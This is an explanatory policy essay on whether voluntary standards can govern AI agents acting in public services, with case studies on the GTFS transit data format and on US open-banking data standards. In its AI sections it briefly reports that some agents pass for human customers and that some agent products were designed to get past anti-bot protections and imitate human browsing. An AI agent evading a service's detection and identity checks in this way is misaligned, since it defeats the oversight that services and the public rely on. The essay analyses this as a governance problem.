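# Can Voluntary Industry Standards Govern AI Agents in Public-Facing Services?

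## What voluntary standards are and why agents raise the question

A woman who has just lost her job asks an AI assistant to apply for unemployment benefit for her. The assistant is an AI agent, software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. It signs in to the benefits office's website with her account and fills in the form. The office has to decide whether to let software submit it. A shop faces much the same decision at its checkout, as does any organisation that runs a public-facing service, meaning a website, app, phone line or office through which it deals with the general public.

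*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing note for senior managers, proposes three checks at this point. First, the office verifies who operates the agent by means of a digital signature, a code that only the operator could have produced. Second, it checks that the woman's permission covers this exact action, has not expired, and has not been cancelled by her. Third, it applies its own limits, such as capping amounts or asking her to confirm again before anything irreversible.

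This works for agents that carry a signature, and some now do. Others run inside the person's own browser or phone, so the office receives the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from her. Bot-detection software can flag odd or unusually heavy traffic, but, as Loosemore points out, it can't establish whether a real customer asked for the action. Without a signature or a record of permission, the office can rely only on its own limits.

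So the office needs companies it may never have dealt with to use a signature format its systems can read, and to keep signing even when a signature might lead a website to turn their agents away. For now, most rules on either point are voluntary standards, which are published technical specifications that no law requires anyone to follow. It isn't obvious that such standards can govern software that acts for large numbers of people where money and legal rights are at stake.

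### Agents people send and agents services run

Organisations also use their own agents to deal with the public. Ukraine's Diia.AI provides government services through a chat window, and Estonia is deploying a digital assistant called Bürokratt. In *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) distinguish the agents that a government deploys from those that citizens deploy "onto" it. The same distinction applies to shops and banks.

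What changes across that line is how much the service can control. A department that buys an agent can write requirements into the contract, test the product before launch and hold the supplier to promises about performance. When a citizen's agent turns up, the department has none of this. It didn't choose the model, it can't see the instructions or audit the reasoning, and it can't tell whether the citizen meant what the agent submitted. Usually it has no contract with the company that built the agent either. Voluntary standards therefore matter most for the agents people send, because a shared rule is one of the few things that could reach them. For a service's own agents, a standard is mostly useful as text to put into a contract, and the contract does the enforcing. (The customer who talks to a shop's agent is worse placed. That customer can't see the agent's instructions and has no supplier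 contract to rely on.)

It is hard to say how many agents are using public services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI driving a surge in demand on a public service. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. But Schmitz and colleagues think most of the effect comes from language models making text easier to produce, rather than from agents. Only some of the 12 services whose volumes they chart show a surge that begins around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Loosemore reads the British evidence in a similar way, arguing that people, professional representatives and campaigns are using AI to write more, but that autonomous agents have not yet flooded services.

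Officials nonetheless expect the agents to come. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of the Australian benefits agency Services Australia, told a conference in September that customers were already experimenting with agents, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). He also said that "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", and that nobody had settled what the government owes a person whose badly configured agent makes a mistake.

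### Who writes voluntary standards

Many of the protocols that carry data between networks come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, meaning an organisation that writes and maintains standards. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) described it as a body of individual volunteers that any interested person can join. It works by "rough consensus and running code", which means a proposal needs broad agreement among engineers and some experience of making it work. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does the equivalent job for the web, but its members are organisations. *Sectors and Strategies of Global Communications Regulation* (Holznagel and Werle, 2004) reported that it had about 500 members at the time, and that Tim Berners-Lee, one of the web's inventors, appeared to have the final say when consensus proved difficult.

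Companies also set up their own consortia. Werle (2000), in *Institutional Aspects of Standardization*, traced the rapid growth of these groups to firms that expected to do better in a private forum than in the established bodies. Some standards spread without any committee, either because companies copy one another or because a dominant firm imposes its own format and leaves smaller competitors and users no choice.

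The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, mostly supports standards work led by industry. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), begun in February, follows this approach, with NIST holding meetings, looking for gaps, publishing voluntary guidelines and researching how agents can prove their identity. This fits a wider US policy. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119 (2016) tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own must explain why in a report filed through NIST. A company may therefore have to meet a voluntary standard to win a government contract.

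Standards bodies themselves cannot compel anyone to use their standards. Alvestrand wrote that an IETF standard describes how to do something for people who want to do it, and that the IETF neither mandates its use nor polices it. The title of Nottingham's *There Are No Standards Police* (2024) comes from the usual reply IETF participants give to newcomers who expect enforcement. Nottingham thinks that hundreds of specifications never catch on for every one that succeeds. He considers this healthy because a committee doesn't have to get everything right if its mistakes can fail in the market. He also grants that wide adoption can leave people with little real choice, since anyone who wants a website has to match what browsers do.

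A company's own policy differs from a voluntary standard, though the law need not require either. A firm writes its terms of use or the rules for its agent and can change them on its own, whereas a standard is meant for unrelated parties to implement. OMB's definition of a voluntary *consensus* standard also requires an open process, a balance of interests with no single one dominating, due process, a route of appeal, and general agreement, though not unanimity. A format that one firm publishes and everyone else copies is voluntary but does not meet these criteria.

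A mandate is a law, regulation or binding order that requires people to follow a standard or achieve an outcome it describes. International trade law makes the same distinction. The US Commerce Department's *Trade Guide* to the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade uses "technical regulations" only for measures that governments impose, and "standards" for voluntary ones. The two can have identical text, but only a technical regulation carries a legal penalty for ignoring it.

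### Interface standards and conduct standards

An interface standard specifies how two systems exchange data or prove their identity, such as the format in which transit agencies publish timetables for journey-planning apps. A conduct standard specifies what a party may or must do, even when it would benefit from doing otherwise. The robots.txt file, in which website owners ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, is closer to a conduct standard because its usefulness depends on visitors avoiding pages they could easily load. Many standards combine both kinds. For example, a standard could specify how agents sign their requests, which is an interface rule, and also include a conduct rule that they must always sign, even on sites whose owners would rather not serve them.

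(The official vocabulary is awkward here. OMB excludes "professional standards of personal conduct" and institutional codes of ethics from its definition of a standard, but includes specifications for the performance and operation of products. An agent is a product whose performance consists largely of conduct, so a rule about its behaviour could plausibly fall on either side.)

Suppose a shop and an agent developer each have to choose a format for orders. If they choose the same one, orders go through and each gains 10; otherwise orders fail and each gets 0. Once they both use the same format, whoever switches alone drops from 10 to 0, so neither switches and nobody has to check that they comply. Economists call this a coordination problem, and Holznagel and Werle write that its solutions tend to be self-enforcing.

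Agreement can still involve conflict. If one format gives the shop 12 and the developer 8, and a rival format gives the reverse, each side has a reason to fight for its favourite. Both formats beat 0, so whichever one they settle on will hold. Werle considers this the typical conflict in compatibility standards. The incentives that keep a good standard in place can also preserve an obsolete one. Holznagel and Werle's example is IPv6, the replacement for the internet's addressing system, which the IETF published as a draft standard in 1998. Equipment makers waited for users to have the new addresses, and users waited for the equipment, although almost everyone agreed that the change was needed.

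Now take two companies whose agents book appointments at a public office, and a rule against grabbing more slots than their users need. If both comply, the calendar works and each company gets 6. If one breaks the rule alone, its users take the good slots and it gets 8, while the company that complied gets 0. If both break it, the calendar clogs and each gets 2. The payoffs to either company look like this:

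| What the company does | The other complies | The other breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 6 | 0 |
| Breaks the rule, no penalty | 8 | 2 |
| Breaks the rule, expected penalty of 2 | 6 | 0 |

Without a penalty, each company earns 2 more by breaking the rule, whatever the other company does. Both therefore break it and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 6 each if both had kept it. This restraint problem is the prisoners' dilemma of game theory. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses the same contrast between the two problems to explain why governments and private bodies play different roles in different kinds of standards.

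A penalty cancels the company's gain from breaking the rule, which is 2 here, when the expected penalty reaches the same amount. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine, so a 10% chance of a fine of 20 is just enough (0.1 × 20 = 2), and anything higher means the company loses by breaking the rule. If the chance of being caught falls to 1%, the fine has to rise to 200. An agent that looks just like a human customer pushes that chance towards zero, and then hardly any realistic fine is large enough. Reliable signatures raise the chance again, so a good interface standard can make a conduct standard much cheaper to enforce.

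Holznagel and Werle conclude that restraint problems need enforceable agreements backed by political authority. That seems a little too strong. The penalty could come from a gatekeeper, a company that can make others follow its rules because losing access to it would hurt them. Rivals who meet every day can also punish each other. If one company breaks the rule and the other responds by breaking it from then on, the first gains 2 once and loses 4 on every later day (it gets 2 instead of 6). The first company therefore does better by complying if it values each day at more than a third of the day before. But this only works if the other company notices the breach and its response hurts. Neither is likely with thousands of agent developers, many of whose agents pass for people.

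The limited evidence on agents fits this picture. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Support was less common among the agents a member of the public would send, with 8 of the 17 chat and browser agents supporting it, compared with 12 of the 13 enterprise products. The survey also found no established standards for how agents should behave on the web, and some products were designed to get past anti-bot protections and imitate human browsing.

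### Four questions to ask of a standard

A standard's publication proves very little about who has adopted it. Many specifications go unused, and a format can be popular with developers without being adopted by the services that would have to accept it.

Whoever runs the process of setting a standard can tilt the result, since the parties to a coordination problem often prefer different solutions. The extreme case is capture, where some parties shape a standard to their own advantage against the interests it is meant to serve. A formally open process reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because companies can afford to send people to meetings for years and most members of the public can't.

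If a company breaks an interface standard, its products may simply stop working, but for a conduct standard, somebody has to detect the breach and make sure the company loses more than it gained.

Governments sometimes turn a voluntary standard into a mandate, as the United States did with the transit timetable format, and a mandate can supply the penalty that a restraint problem lacks. Nottingham worries that if a government steers the writing of a specification and then makes it compulsory before the market has tried it, nobody gets the chance to find out whether it is any good.

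## Transit schedules: how GTFS spread and became a US requirement

The General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS) is a format in which a bus or rail operator publishes its stops, routes and timetable so that any journey-planning app can read them. It is one of the most widely used interface standards that directly benefit the public. It spread for about seventeen years before any US federal rule required it.

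In 2005 Bibiana McHugh, an IT manager at TriMet, the transit agency in Portland, Oregon, found while travelling that she could easily get driving directions in a strange city but not bus directions. She tells the story in Beyond Transparency's *Pioneering Open Data Standards*. Her first inquiries to mapping companies were unsuccessful, but a writer then introduced her to Chris Harrelson, a Google engineer. Harrelson was already building a transit planner in the 20% of his working time that Google let engineers spend on their own projects, but he had no timetables for it. TriMet's technology chief exported the agency's data on the night of their first discussion. The export script took less than an hour to write because TriMet already kept its routes, stops and times in one database. Google Transit launched on 7 December 2005, covering only the Portland area.

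At a workshop before the launch, people from agencies in Seattle, Chicago, New York and elsewhere had worried that sharing their data would benefit only Google. The publicity changed their minds, and department heads began calling to ask how they could be next. TriMet, Google and several of these agencies turned Portland's export into a shared format, then called the Google Transit Feed Specification, and five more cities joined in September 2006. Its designers kept it to plain text that anyone could edit in a spreadsheet, so agencies without programmers could take part, though one critic called this "technically old-fashioned and brittle".

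### One bus trip as a feed

A feed is a zip archive of text files. Suppose a small agency runs a number 10 bus from the station to the hospital, leaving at 8:00 on weekdays and arriving at 8:12. Leaving out the header rows and some columns, its feed looks like this:

| File | Line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `stops.txt` | `S1,Station,45.520,-122.680` | Stop S1, its name, latitude and longitude |
| `stops.txt` | `S2,Hospital,45.530,-122.650` | The same for stop S2 |
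| `routes.txt` | `R10,10,3` | Route R10, which riders know as the 10 (code 3 means a bus) |
| `trips.txt` | `R10,WK,T1` | Trip T1 on route R10, on the days that WK covers |
| `stop_times.txt` | `T1,08:00:00,08:00:00,S1,1` | T1 arrives at and leaves S1 at 8:00, its first stop |
| `stop_times.txt` | `T1,08:12:00,08:12:00,S2,2` | T1 reaches S2 at 8:12, its second stop |
| `calendar.txt` | `WK,1,1,1,1,1,0,0,20260901,20261218` | WK covers Monday to Friday, 1 September to 18 December 2026 |

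Another file, `agency.txt`, holds the operator's name, website and time zone. When a rider at the station asks the app for a bus to the hospital on a Tuesday morning, the app uses the coordinates to find S1 and S2. It then looks in `stop_times.txt` for a trip that stops at S1 before S2, finds T1, checks that T1 runs on that date, and offers the number 10 at 8:00. If the agency forgets to publish a new feed before 18 December, the app shows no bus the following Monday, although the bus still runs.

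The format has since grown to more than 30 files and 200 fields, according to *TransitGPT* (2024), although a basic feed still needs only a few of them.

### Why one large app was enough

If an agency spends c a year producing a feed and keeping it current, and each app that uses the feed brings in a yearly benefit b through extra fares and fewer calls to the enquiry line, then with n apps the agency gains n × b − c. Publishing therefore pays once n is greater than c/b. If c is $10,000 and b is $500, the agency needs more than 20 apps. But developers won't write apps for data that doesn't exist, so agencies and developers can wait for each other indefinitely, much as network operators did over IPv6.

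Google Maps ended the wait because b, the yearly benefit it brought an agency, was so large. An agency will publish for one app if that app reaches enough people to bring the agency $15,000 a year. Later apps can download the same file at almost no extra cost to the agency, so small developers got data they could never have persuaded agencies to produce for them.

Publishing a feed is less worthwhile for a small agency, because much of the cost c is the same however few buses it runs, while the benefit b falls with ridership. With a tenth of the riders, the agency gets $1,500 from the same large app, against a cost that might still be near $10,000. Adoption roughly followed this pattern. ViBE Lab's *Technology adoption by public agencies* (2025), from a Harvard research group, found that agencies with higher ridership, in areas with several operators, were likely to have adopted sooner. Caltrans'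 *Benchmarking* (2021), from California's transport department, counted 164 of 199 eligible agencies with feeds before a state programme began helping, and those 164 carried 98% of the state's passenger trips. In 2020 the programme got feeds made for 27 more agencies, raising coverage from 82% to 96%. For most of the 27, the benefit from Google had probably never been enough to justify the cost.

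Vendors also lowered c. Many agencies pay a company to produce their feed, and firms that sell scheduling software added a GTFS export. *Life and Growth of Transport Data Standards*, by Trillium Transit, one of these vendors, credits Google's free trip planner with starting adoption, but also credits the agencies, hobbyists and independent professionals who spent years arguing for GTFS. On Trillium's account, a good specification won't spread just because it works.

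The available counts show that GTFS grew, but they measure different things, and one feed can cover several agencies. The Open Data Institute warned in *GTFS & GTFS-RT* (2018) that accurate figures were hard to obtain. The count for 2010 comes from Streetsblog San Francisco's *How Google and Portland's TriMet Set the Standard for Open Transit Data* (2010).

| Date | Adoption | Source |
|---|---|---|
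| December 2005 | 1 agency on Google Transit | Beyond Transparency |
| September 2006 | 6 cities on Google Transit | Beyond Transparency |
| January 2010 | Over 100 US operators on Google Maps, over 400 worldwide | Streetsblog San Francisco |
| 2013 | Over 700 agencies | Open Data Institute |
| January 2019 | 944 feeds in one public directory | Caltrans |
| January 2021 | 1,327 feeds in the same directory | Caltrans |
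| 2024 | Over 10,000 agencies in over 100 countries | *TransitGPT* |

Passing the threshold gave an agency a reason to produce a feed, but much less reason to share it with everyone. In 2010 the transit authorities of New York and New Jersey had licensed their data only to Google. They already had most of the benefit, so another app would have added little. Some agencies hoped to sell their data, and others feared bad press. City-Go-Round, a site that the non-profit Front Seat built in 2009 with several partners, published a top-ten list of operators that kept their data closed. Its chief technology officer told Streetsblog San Francisco that the operators only had to post a link to a file they already had. Meanwhile, developers copied timetables off agency websites or filed public records requests, and McHugh writes that the requests reminded agencies how much easier it was to publish once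 for everybody. In a survey that the National Academies Press published in 2015, 57 of 69 responding agencies provided open data, and half had started between 2010 and 2012. The campaign probably helped, though smartphones were spreading in the same years and would have raised the benefit of publishing anyway.

### From Google's format to a shared one

Google's name became an obstacle. Agencies didn't want to look as if they were handing public data to one company, and developers were reluctant to build on a format with a competitor's brand in its name. Around the start of 2010 the G came to stand for General instead of Google, and McHugh calls the effect "transformative". Google's control changed much less. In 2018 the Open Data Institute still listed Google as the owner, with the final say over governance and official extensions, although anyone could propose a change and vote on it. Contributors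 had to sign Google's licence agreement. Trillium Transit noticed that hobbyists found this easier than organisations did, and some organisations said the lack of neutral ground kept them from participating fully.

Coordination of GTFS gradually moved to MobilityData, which began in 2015 as a project of the Rocky Mountain Institute, an American energy non-profit, and became independent in 2019. De Konink (2020), in *The appearance of MobilityData and the effect on the GTFS ecosystem*, complained that the organisation didn't disclose its sponsors, and asked whether a "lobby organisation" that didn't run any transit software should draft major changes for those who did. MobilityData's director, Leo Frachet, answered that 13 companies had given money and that some had taken almost two years to agree to be named. The worry about capture had some basis, as only three of the 11 voting members,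 who elect the board, were transit agencies, while four were software vendors and four were app makers. Frachet also said that the staff gave priority to voting members' needs in choosing what to work on.

But membership carried no extra vote on the text of GTFS. Under the rules that applied until July 2025, a change needed unanimous support from at least three contributors, so a single objector could stop it. This strongly protected the standard against capture by any one company, but slowed changes somewhat. Cripotos (2025), in *PR #544 [Governance] New GTFS Schedule Governance Proposal*, reported that the vote to replace this rule passed seven to nil. Google cast one of the seven votes, alongside app and data companies, the Boston and San Francisco Bay Area transit agencies and Washington State's transport department.

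*Introduction to GTFS Governance* sets out the new procedure. At least five contributors, including two who produce feeds and two who consume them, must agree unanimously to test a change. At least one producer and one consumer then try it. The final vote needs 80% approval, so one of five voters can now object without blocking the change. Turnout is very low for a format with this many users. The *GTFS Changes* mailing list shows that a change passed in February 2026 with six votes. The official text is still in Google's online repository.

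Google still influences GTFS, but more through which features Google Maps reads than through its vote. Mobility Database's *GTFS Features Adoption Tracker*, which compares ten apps and routing programs, puts support at 92% for the basic features, 28% for flexible services such as dial-a-ride, and 26% for fares. As of May 2026 Google read none of the newer fare features, so an agency gains nothing from the largest user of its data by publishing them. Rome2Rio, a travel-search site, doesn't read them either, but might if it were confident that agencies would supply them consistently. With each new feature, agencies and apps can end up waiting for each other again.

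### Poor data in a good format

If an app can't open an agency's feed, it drops the feed, and the agency soon finds out. If the feed opens but has an old timetable, the rider at the stop is the one harmed. *Making Public Transit Data Universally Accessible*, from the GTFS documentation, calls out-of-date data "almost worse than no feed at all". Free validation programs, this field's conformance tests, mostly check formatting and can't confirm that a bus really leaves at 8:00.

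In October 2020 the California programme checked a sample of 100 agencies. Only 36% had timetable feeds with no formatting problems, and 35% offered the data on open terms, according to Caltrans. TransitCenter's *The Data Transit Riders Want* (2018) found that many agencies released poor data, which made travel harder whichever app riders used. TransitCenter blamed the lack of a champion in senior management, which left data departments with only enough money to maintain what they already had. App developers corrected the data by hand, and RMI's *Making Transit Apps Work* reported that several teams often fixed the same feed in parallel.

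The feeds had spread without anyone checking up on the agencies, because publishing was in their interest. Agencies had less reason to keep the data current, since one that let its data go stale lost only a little of the benefit and saved most of the annual cost.

### The federal requirement

The US requirement grew out of a data-collection provision in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. The act told the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which funds local transit, to collect data on "geographic service area coverage" through the National Transit Database, the set of returns that transit agencies file each year. The phrase doesn't mention GTFS, but on 7 July 2022 FTA proposed to meet the duty by collecting GTFS feeds, and it adopted the plan on 3 March 2023. In its final notice (Federal Register, 2023), FTA explained that GTFS was already standardised and widely used.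 Interline, a company that runs a directory of feeds, reported in *US Federal Transit Administration finalizes plan to collect GTFS URLs* that agencies would start submitting in October 2023.

The requirement covers agencies that run fixed routes by bus, rail or ferry. Each must keep a public feed with files for the agency, stops, routes, trips, stop times and calendar, and must update it for long-term service changes, which don't include street closures. Every year the agency certifies that its links work and are current. FTA tests the links periodically and inspects some of the files, but it encourages rather than requires agencies to run a format checker first. Under the database's general rules, the agency's chief executive certifies the data, and FTA may reject a report that isn't in full compliance (Federal Transit Administration, 2025). Since the government uses the annual data to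 divide up grants, a rejected report could be costly. It is unclear how often FTA has rejected a report over a bad feed.

Eight commenters objected that small, rural and tribal operators lacked the staff to comply. FTA pointed them to free spreadsheet templates and free hosting, but refused to make reporting optional because the law didn't allow it. It also declined to help develop GTFS. FTA tied its requirement to the GTFS text as it stood on 9 May 2022, so later changes by the GTFS community don't automatically become federal requirements.

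FTA has twice dropped plans that departed from the standard. In 2022 it wanted to require a file that GTFS lists as optional, but it withdrew the requirement after commenters pointed this out. In 2024 it proposed several further changes, including one that would have made agencies identify themselves in their feeds by their federal database number (Federal Transit Administration, 2024). Fifteen of the 18 comments on that idea opposed it, and some argued that agencies would have to make a separate feed just for the government. FTA dropped the idea and decided to match the numbers itself (Federal Transit Administration, *National Transit Database Reporting Changes and Clarifications*, 2025). The 2025 notice did, however, require the optional file `shapes.txt`, which traces a route's path on the map, from report year 2025 for the largest class of reporters and from 2026 for smaller, rural and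 tribal ones.

In January 2026, the Federal Transit Administration's *Rescission of the National Transit Database Weekly Reference Reporting Requirement* cancelled a weekly ridership report that the 2023 notice had created, but the GTFS requirement from that notice stayed in place.

Compliance is documented in a list of links, with no overall rate. The Federal Transit Administration's *General Transit Feed Specification Weblinks*, last updated in April 2026, marks the agencies that received a waiver for report year 2024 and those that supplied their data in another form. FTA notes that "in many cases" an agency couldn't provide a public link but could produce the files. After an early release of the data, Interline's *US National Transit Database releases data and requests more feedback* asked FTA to steer agencies towards public, permanent links. It also asked that agencies send the government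 the same feed they give to apps; otherwise, an agency can satisfy FTA with a file that no rider's app uses.

In California, at least, the agencies serving most riders had published GTFS data before the law passed. The law's main additions are probably feeds from the smallest operators, for which publishing had cost too much relative to the benefit, and a yearly certification that gives someone senior a reason to make sure the data is maintained.

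### Transit standards without the same start

Google was the first user of GTFS and also of GTFS-Realtime, which carries delays, vehicle positions and service alerts. It developed GTFS-Realtime in 2011 with transit agencies in six cities. GTFS-Realtime costs agencies more than GTFS because they need tracking equipment on their vehicles and software that publishes continuously. The California check found an average of 4.3 problems per agency in real-time data, compared with 1.2 per timetable feed. Several commenters asked FTA to require GTFS-Realtime in 2023, and it refused, partly because many agencies would already struggle with the basic feed. Only about 100 agencies were using the GTFS extension for dial-a-ride services by then, so FTA wrote its own form for those services.

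The European Union has relied more on law. Its rules on travel information call for timetables in a format called NeTEx and real-time data in one called SIRI, both from the European standards body CEN. NeTEx can describe far more of an operator's network than GTFS can. Yet Caltrans found that many operators who must publish NeTEx also publish GTFS, because global trip planners such as Google Maps read only GTFS. Caltrans promotes GTFS, so it isn't a neutral source. A mandate can make an agency publish data at cost c, but it doesn't create the apps that provide the benefit b.

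An older American standard, Transit Communications Interface Profiles, had neither a mandate nor a large user of its data. Trillium Transit blames its failure on a development process that never required a working implementation. The standard proved impractical, and hardly anyone uses it.

The current candidates are TIDES, for records of what vehicles did and how many people they carried, and TODS, for operational schedules such as drivers' shifts. Both are for use within the industry, so no map company is waiting for them. Merrell (2026), in *Learning the Right Lessons from GTFS*, argues that their supporters copy GTFS too literally. Riders could see the point of GTFS at once, and agencies could link it to ridership. Promising the same of TIDES or TODS would lead to disappointment, because their value lies in running a transit system better. Merrell agrees that the rise of GTFS was inseparable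 from Google Maps, but rejects the conclusion that a standard needs one powerful owner or product, arguing that new standards need to reproduce the alignment of incentives between many parties.

People who were there disagree about how much Google mattered. City-Go-Round's Matt Lerner said in 2010 that agencies would never have put their data into a standard format without a really big company. Harrelson, who worked for Google, thought TriMet and other public agencies had been just as important. The threshold suggests that Lerner was right about adoption. Google didn't need to own the format, and having its name on it even slowed adoption, but some reader of the data had to be large enough to push b past c before other apps existed. Merrell's alternative could work if many smaller users commit at about the same time, or if somebody pays the early costs, as California did, but either route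 takes more organising than GTFS needed.

A developer deciding whether its AI agents should sign their requests faces the same calculation. Signing costs c, and b comes only from websites that treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. One very large website or network could play the role Google Maps played in 2005. But while transit agencies gave up almost nothing by publishing their timetables, signing makes an AI agent easier to refuse, so b could be negative for some developers.

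## Bank account data: screen scraping, the FDX standard and the fight over a mandate

A bank, unlike a transit agency, can lose money by sharing its data. A budgeting app that sees a customer's balance can recommend a rival's savings account, and a payment app can replace the bank's credit card for a purchase. American banks and app makers have disagreed about the terms of sharing for about twenty years. For much of that time, apps collected the data anyway with customers' passwords.

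### Logging in as the customer

Screen scraping begins when a budgeting app asks a new user for the username and password she uses at her bank. The app usually passes them to a data aggregator, a company that maintains connections to many banks and sells apps access to them. The aggregator's software opens the bank's login page and types in her details. If the bank texts a code to her phone, the app asks her to enter it. The software then loads the pages that list her balances and transactions, finds the numbers in the page layout and saves them. It keeps the password so that it can log in again without her, often every day. To the bank this looks much like the customer logging in, though heavy traffic from an aggregator's servers can reveal the scraping.

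Screen scraping spread quickly because it needed only the customer's agreement. Banks already showed people their accounts online, so an app could launch without waiting for banks to build anything. In *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, estimated that at least 100 million Americans had let a third party into their accounts by 2022. It also estimated that third parties accessed accounts, or tried to, between 50 billion and 100 billion times that year. Both figures cover every method of access, including scraping.

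The CFPB named two risks, the spread of copied passwords and the collection of more data than the app needs. The second follows from the first, because software that logs in as the customer can see whatever she sees, so a budgeting app can also see her mortgage. A password can also let its holder move money. If she wants to cut off one app, the only sure way is to change the password, which disconnects all her other apps too.

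### What a token changes

The safer alternative is an application programming interface (API), a channel that the bank builds for software rather than people. Instead of a password, the app holds a token, a long random string that the bank issues to one app for one customer and can cancel on its own. Here is how a budgeting app would typically use one, with the consumer protections from the CFPB's 2024 rule added:

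1. The app tells the customer what data it wants and why, names any aggregator involved, and asks for her signature.
2. The app sends her to the bank's own website, where she logs in. She shares her current account and leaves out the mortgage. The app never sees her password.
3. The bank issues a token that works only for reading that account.
4. Each morning the app sends the token with a request for new transactions. The bank checks it and returns each transaction with its date, amount and payee in labelled fields, so a redesign of the website breaks nothing.
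5. After a year the app has to ask her again. If she doesn't answer, it must stop collecting.
6. If she disconnects the app sooner, it must notify the bank and the aggregator. The bank cancels the token and the next request fails. Her password and her other apps carry on as before.

The bank can enforce much of this by itself, because a cancelled token stops working. But the app must also stop using the data it already has, unless it still reasonably needs the data for the service she asked for, and the bank can't see whether the app has stopped. An interface standard can control access to her data, but not what the app does with transactions it has already collected.

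### Why agreeing on a format wasn't enough

Shared formats for bank data are older than most of the apps that use the data. Open Financial Exchange (OFX), introduced in 1997, let personal finance programs download statements. Bank of America, Citigroup, E\*TRADE and TD Waterhouse joined its consortium in 2001. OFX standardized the layout of the data, but programs using its early versions still sent the customer's username and password.

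The Financial Data Exchange (FDX) started in 2018 inside the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a non-profit through which financial firms warn one another about security threats. It now maintains OFX alongside its own newer API standard. By September 2024 it had over 200 member organisations in the United States and Canada, including banks, aggregators, app makers and consumer groups, according to the CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2025). Membership is a weak measure of adoption, since a company can join a standards body without using its standard.

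The members had different reasons for being there. Banks wanted customers' passwords out of other companies' databases, and the CFPB thought they also had an interest in keeping some control over the system. For an app, an API is more reliable than software that breaks when a bank changes its website. Aggregators had mixed incentives. An API saves them trouble too, but most third-party access ran through a handful of them because connecting to each bank was hard. If every bank offered the same interface, apps could connect directly and do without them. The CFPB thought the aggregators were profiting from the lack of progress.

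Nearly everyone agreed that something safer should replace screen scraping, but the replacement came slowly. FDX's standard describes how to send data once a bank decides to send it. It doesn't require the bank to build the interface, and each bank and aggregator still had to negotiate which data to share and on what terms. The cost was hardest on small banks, as it was on small transit agencies. *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, found that APIs were most common at larger banks.

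Scraping also weakened banks' bargaining position with apps. A bank couldn't keep its data from apps by refusing to build an API, because they could still get it with customers' passwords. Scraping also limited what banks could charge for API access, since an app that could scrape a customer's account for, say, 50 cents a year had no reason to pay the bank 60 cents for a connection. That limit no longer applies once a bank can reliably detect and block scrapers.

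### Section 1033 and a recognised standards body

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial law that followed the 2008 crisis, requires financial companies to give consumers their account data in electronic form on request, subject to rules that the CFPB would write. It also tells the CFPB to promote standardised formats. The section is roughly 335 words long, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*, and it left most of the hard questions to the agency. The CFPB asked for information in 2016, proposed a rule in October 2023 and finalised it in October 2024.

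The rule covered card issuers, payment companies and banks with at least $850 million in assets. They had to give customers, and any third party a customer authorised, 24 months of transactions, account terms and other details for free. The largest had until April 2026 to comply and the smallest until April 2030. A bank couldn't meet the requirement by letting apps scrape its website, although the rule didn't ban scraping, as the law firm Sidley's *CFPB Releases Final Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* points out. Apps had to promise to collect and keep only what the customer's chosen service reasonably required. Selling the data or using it for targeted advertising didn't count as reasonably required.

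The rule gave FDX's standard some legal weight without making it compulsory. It prescribed no particular technology, so a bank could use another format. But following a standard from a body that the CFPB had recognised would provide "some indicia of compliance", meaning evidence in the bank's favour if a regulator asked, though not proof. The Federal Transit Administration had gone further with GTFS by making the files compulsory.

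To win recognition, a standards body had to be transparent and meet much the same criteria that OMB sets for voluntary consensus standards. To qualify, FDX's board approved reforms in April 2024, and the organisation separated from its parent. Financial Data Exchange's *Application to the CFPB* (2024) states that the reforms were meant to meet the CFPB's criteria. This is some of the best evidence that a government can make a private standards body fairer without writing any of its standards.

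The CFPB recognised FDX on 8 January 2025, for five years. Its main concern was to keep either banks or apps from dominating. FDX's board has 26 seats: 12 for companies that hold data, such as banks, 12 for companies that receive it, such as apps, and two for non-commercial members such as consumer groups. Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. With everyone present that is 18 votes, so the banks' side would need at least four votes from the apps' side even if both non-commercial directors agreed with it. This protection depends on attendance, because the CFPB's order sets the minimum quorum at a majority of directors, including three from each side. If all 12 directors from the banks' side attended and only three from the apps' side did, the banks' side could pass a standard alone.

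FDX also had to adopt a policy to stop members from influencing standards through extra payments, and it had to give non-members the recognised standards free of charge. Standards it had published before recognition did not count until the new board adopted them again. From early 2026 it had to report to the CFPB every quarter on market adoption, with a list of the companies that had access to its recognised standards, unless it opened a public register. The order set no conditions on the content of any standard.

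America's Credit Unions generally didn't support the rule, but the trade group had backed quick recognition of an established standards body and had cited FDX as an example, according to its *CFPB approves FDX application to issue standards for open banking*.

### The lawsuit and the regulator's reversal

On the day the CFPB finished the rule, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, sued together with the Kentucky Bankers Association and Forcht Bank, a Kentucky lender, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. In May 2025 the Financial Technology Association, an app industry group, won permission to join the case and defend the rule. The CFPB, under new leadership, soon told the court that its own rule was "unlawful and should be set aside", which left the association defending the rule against the regulator.

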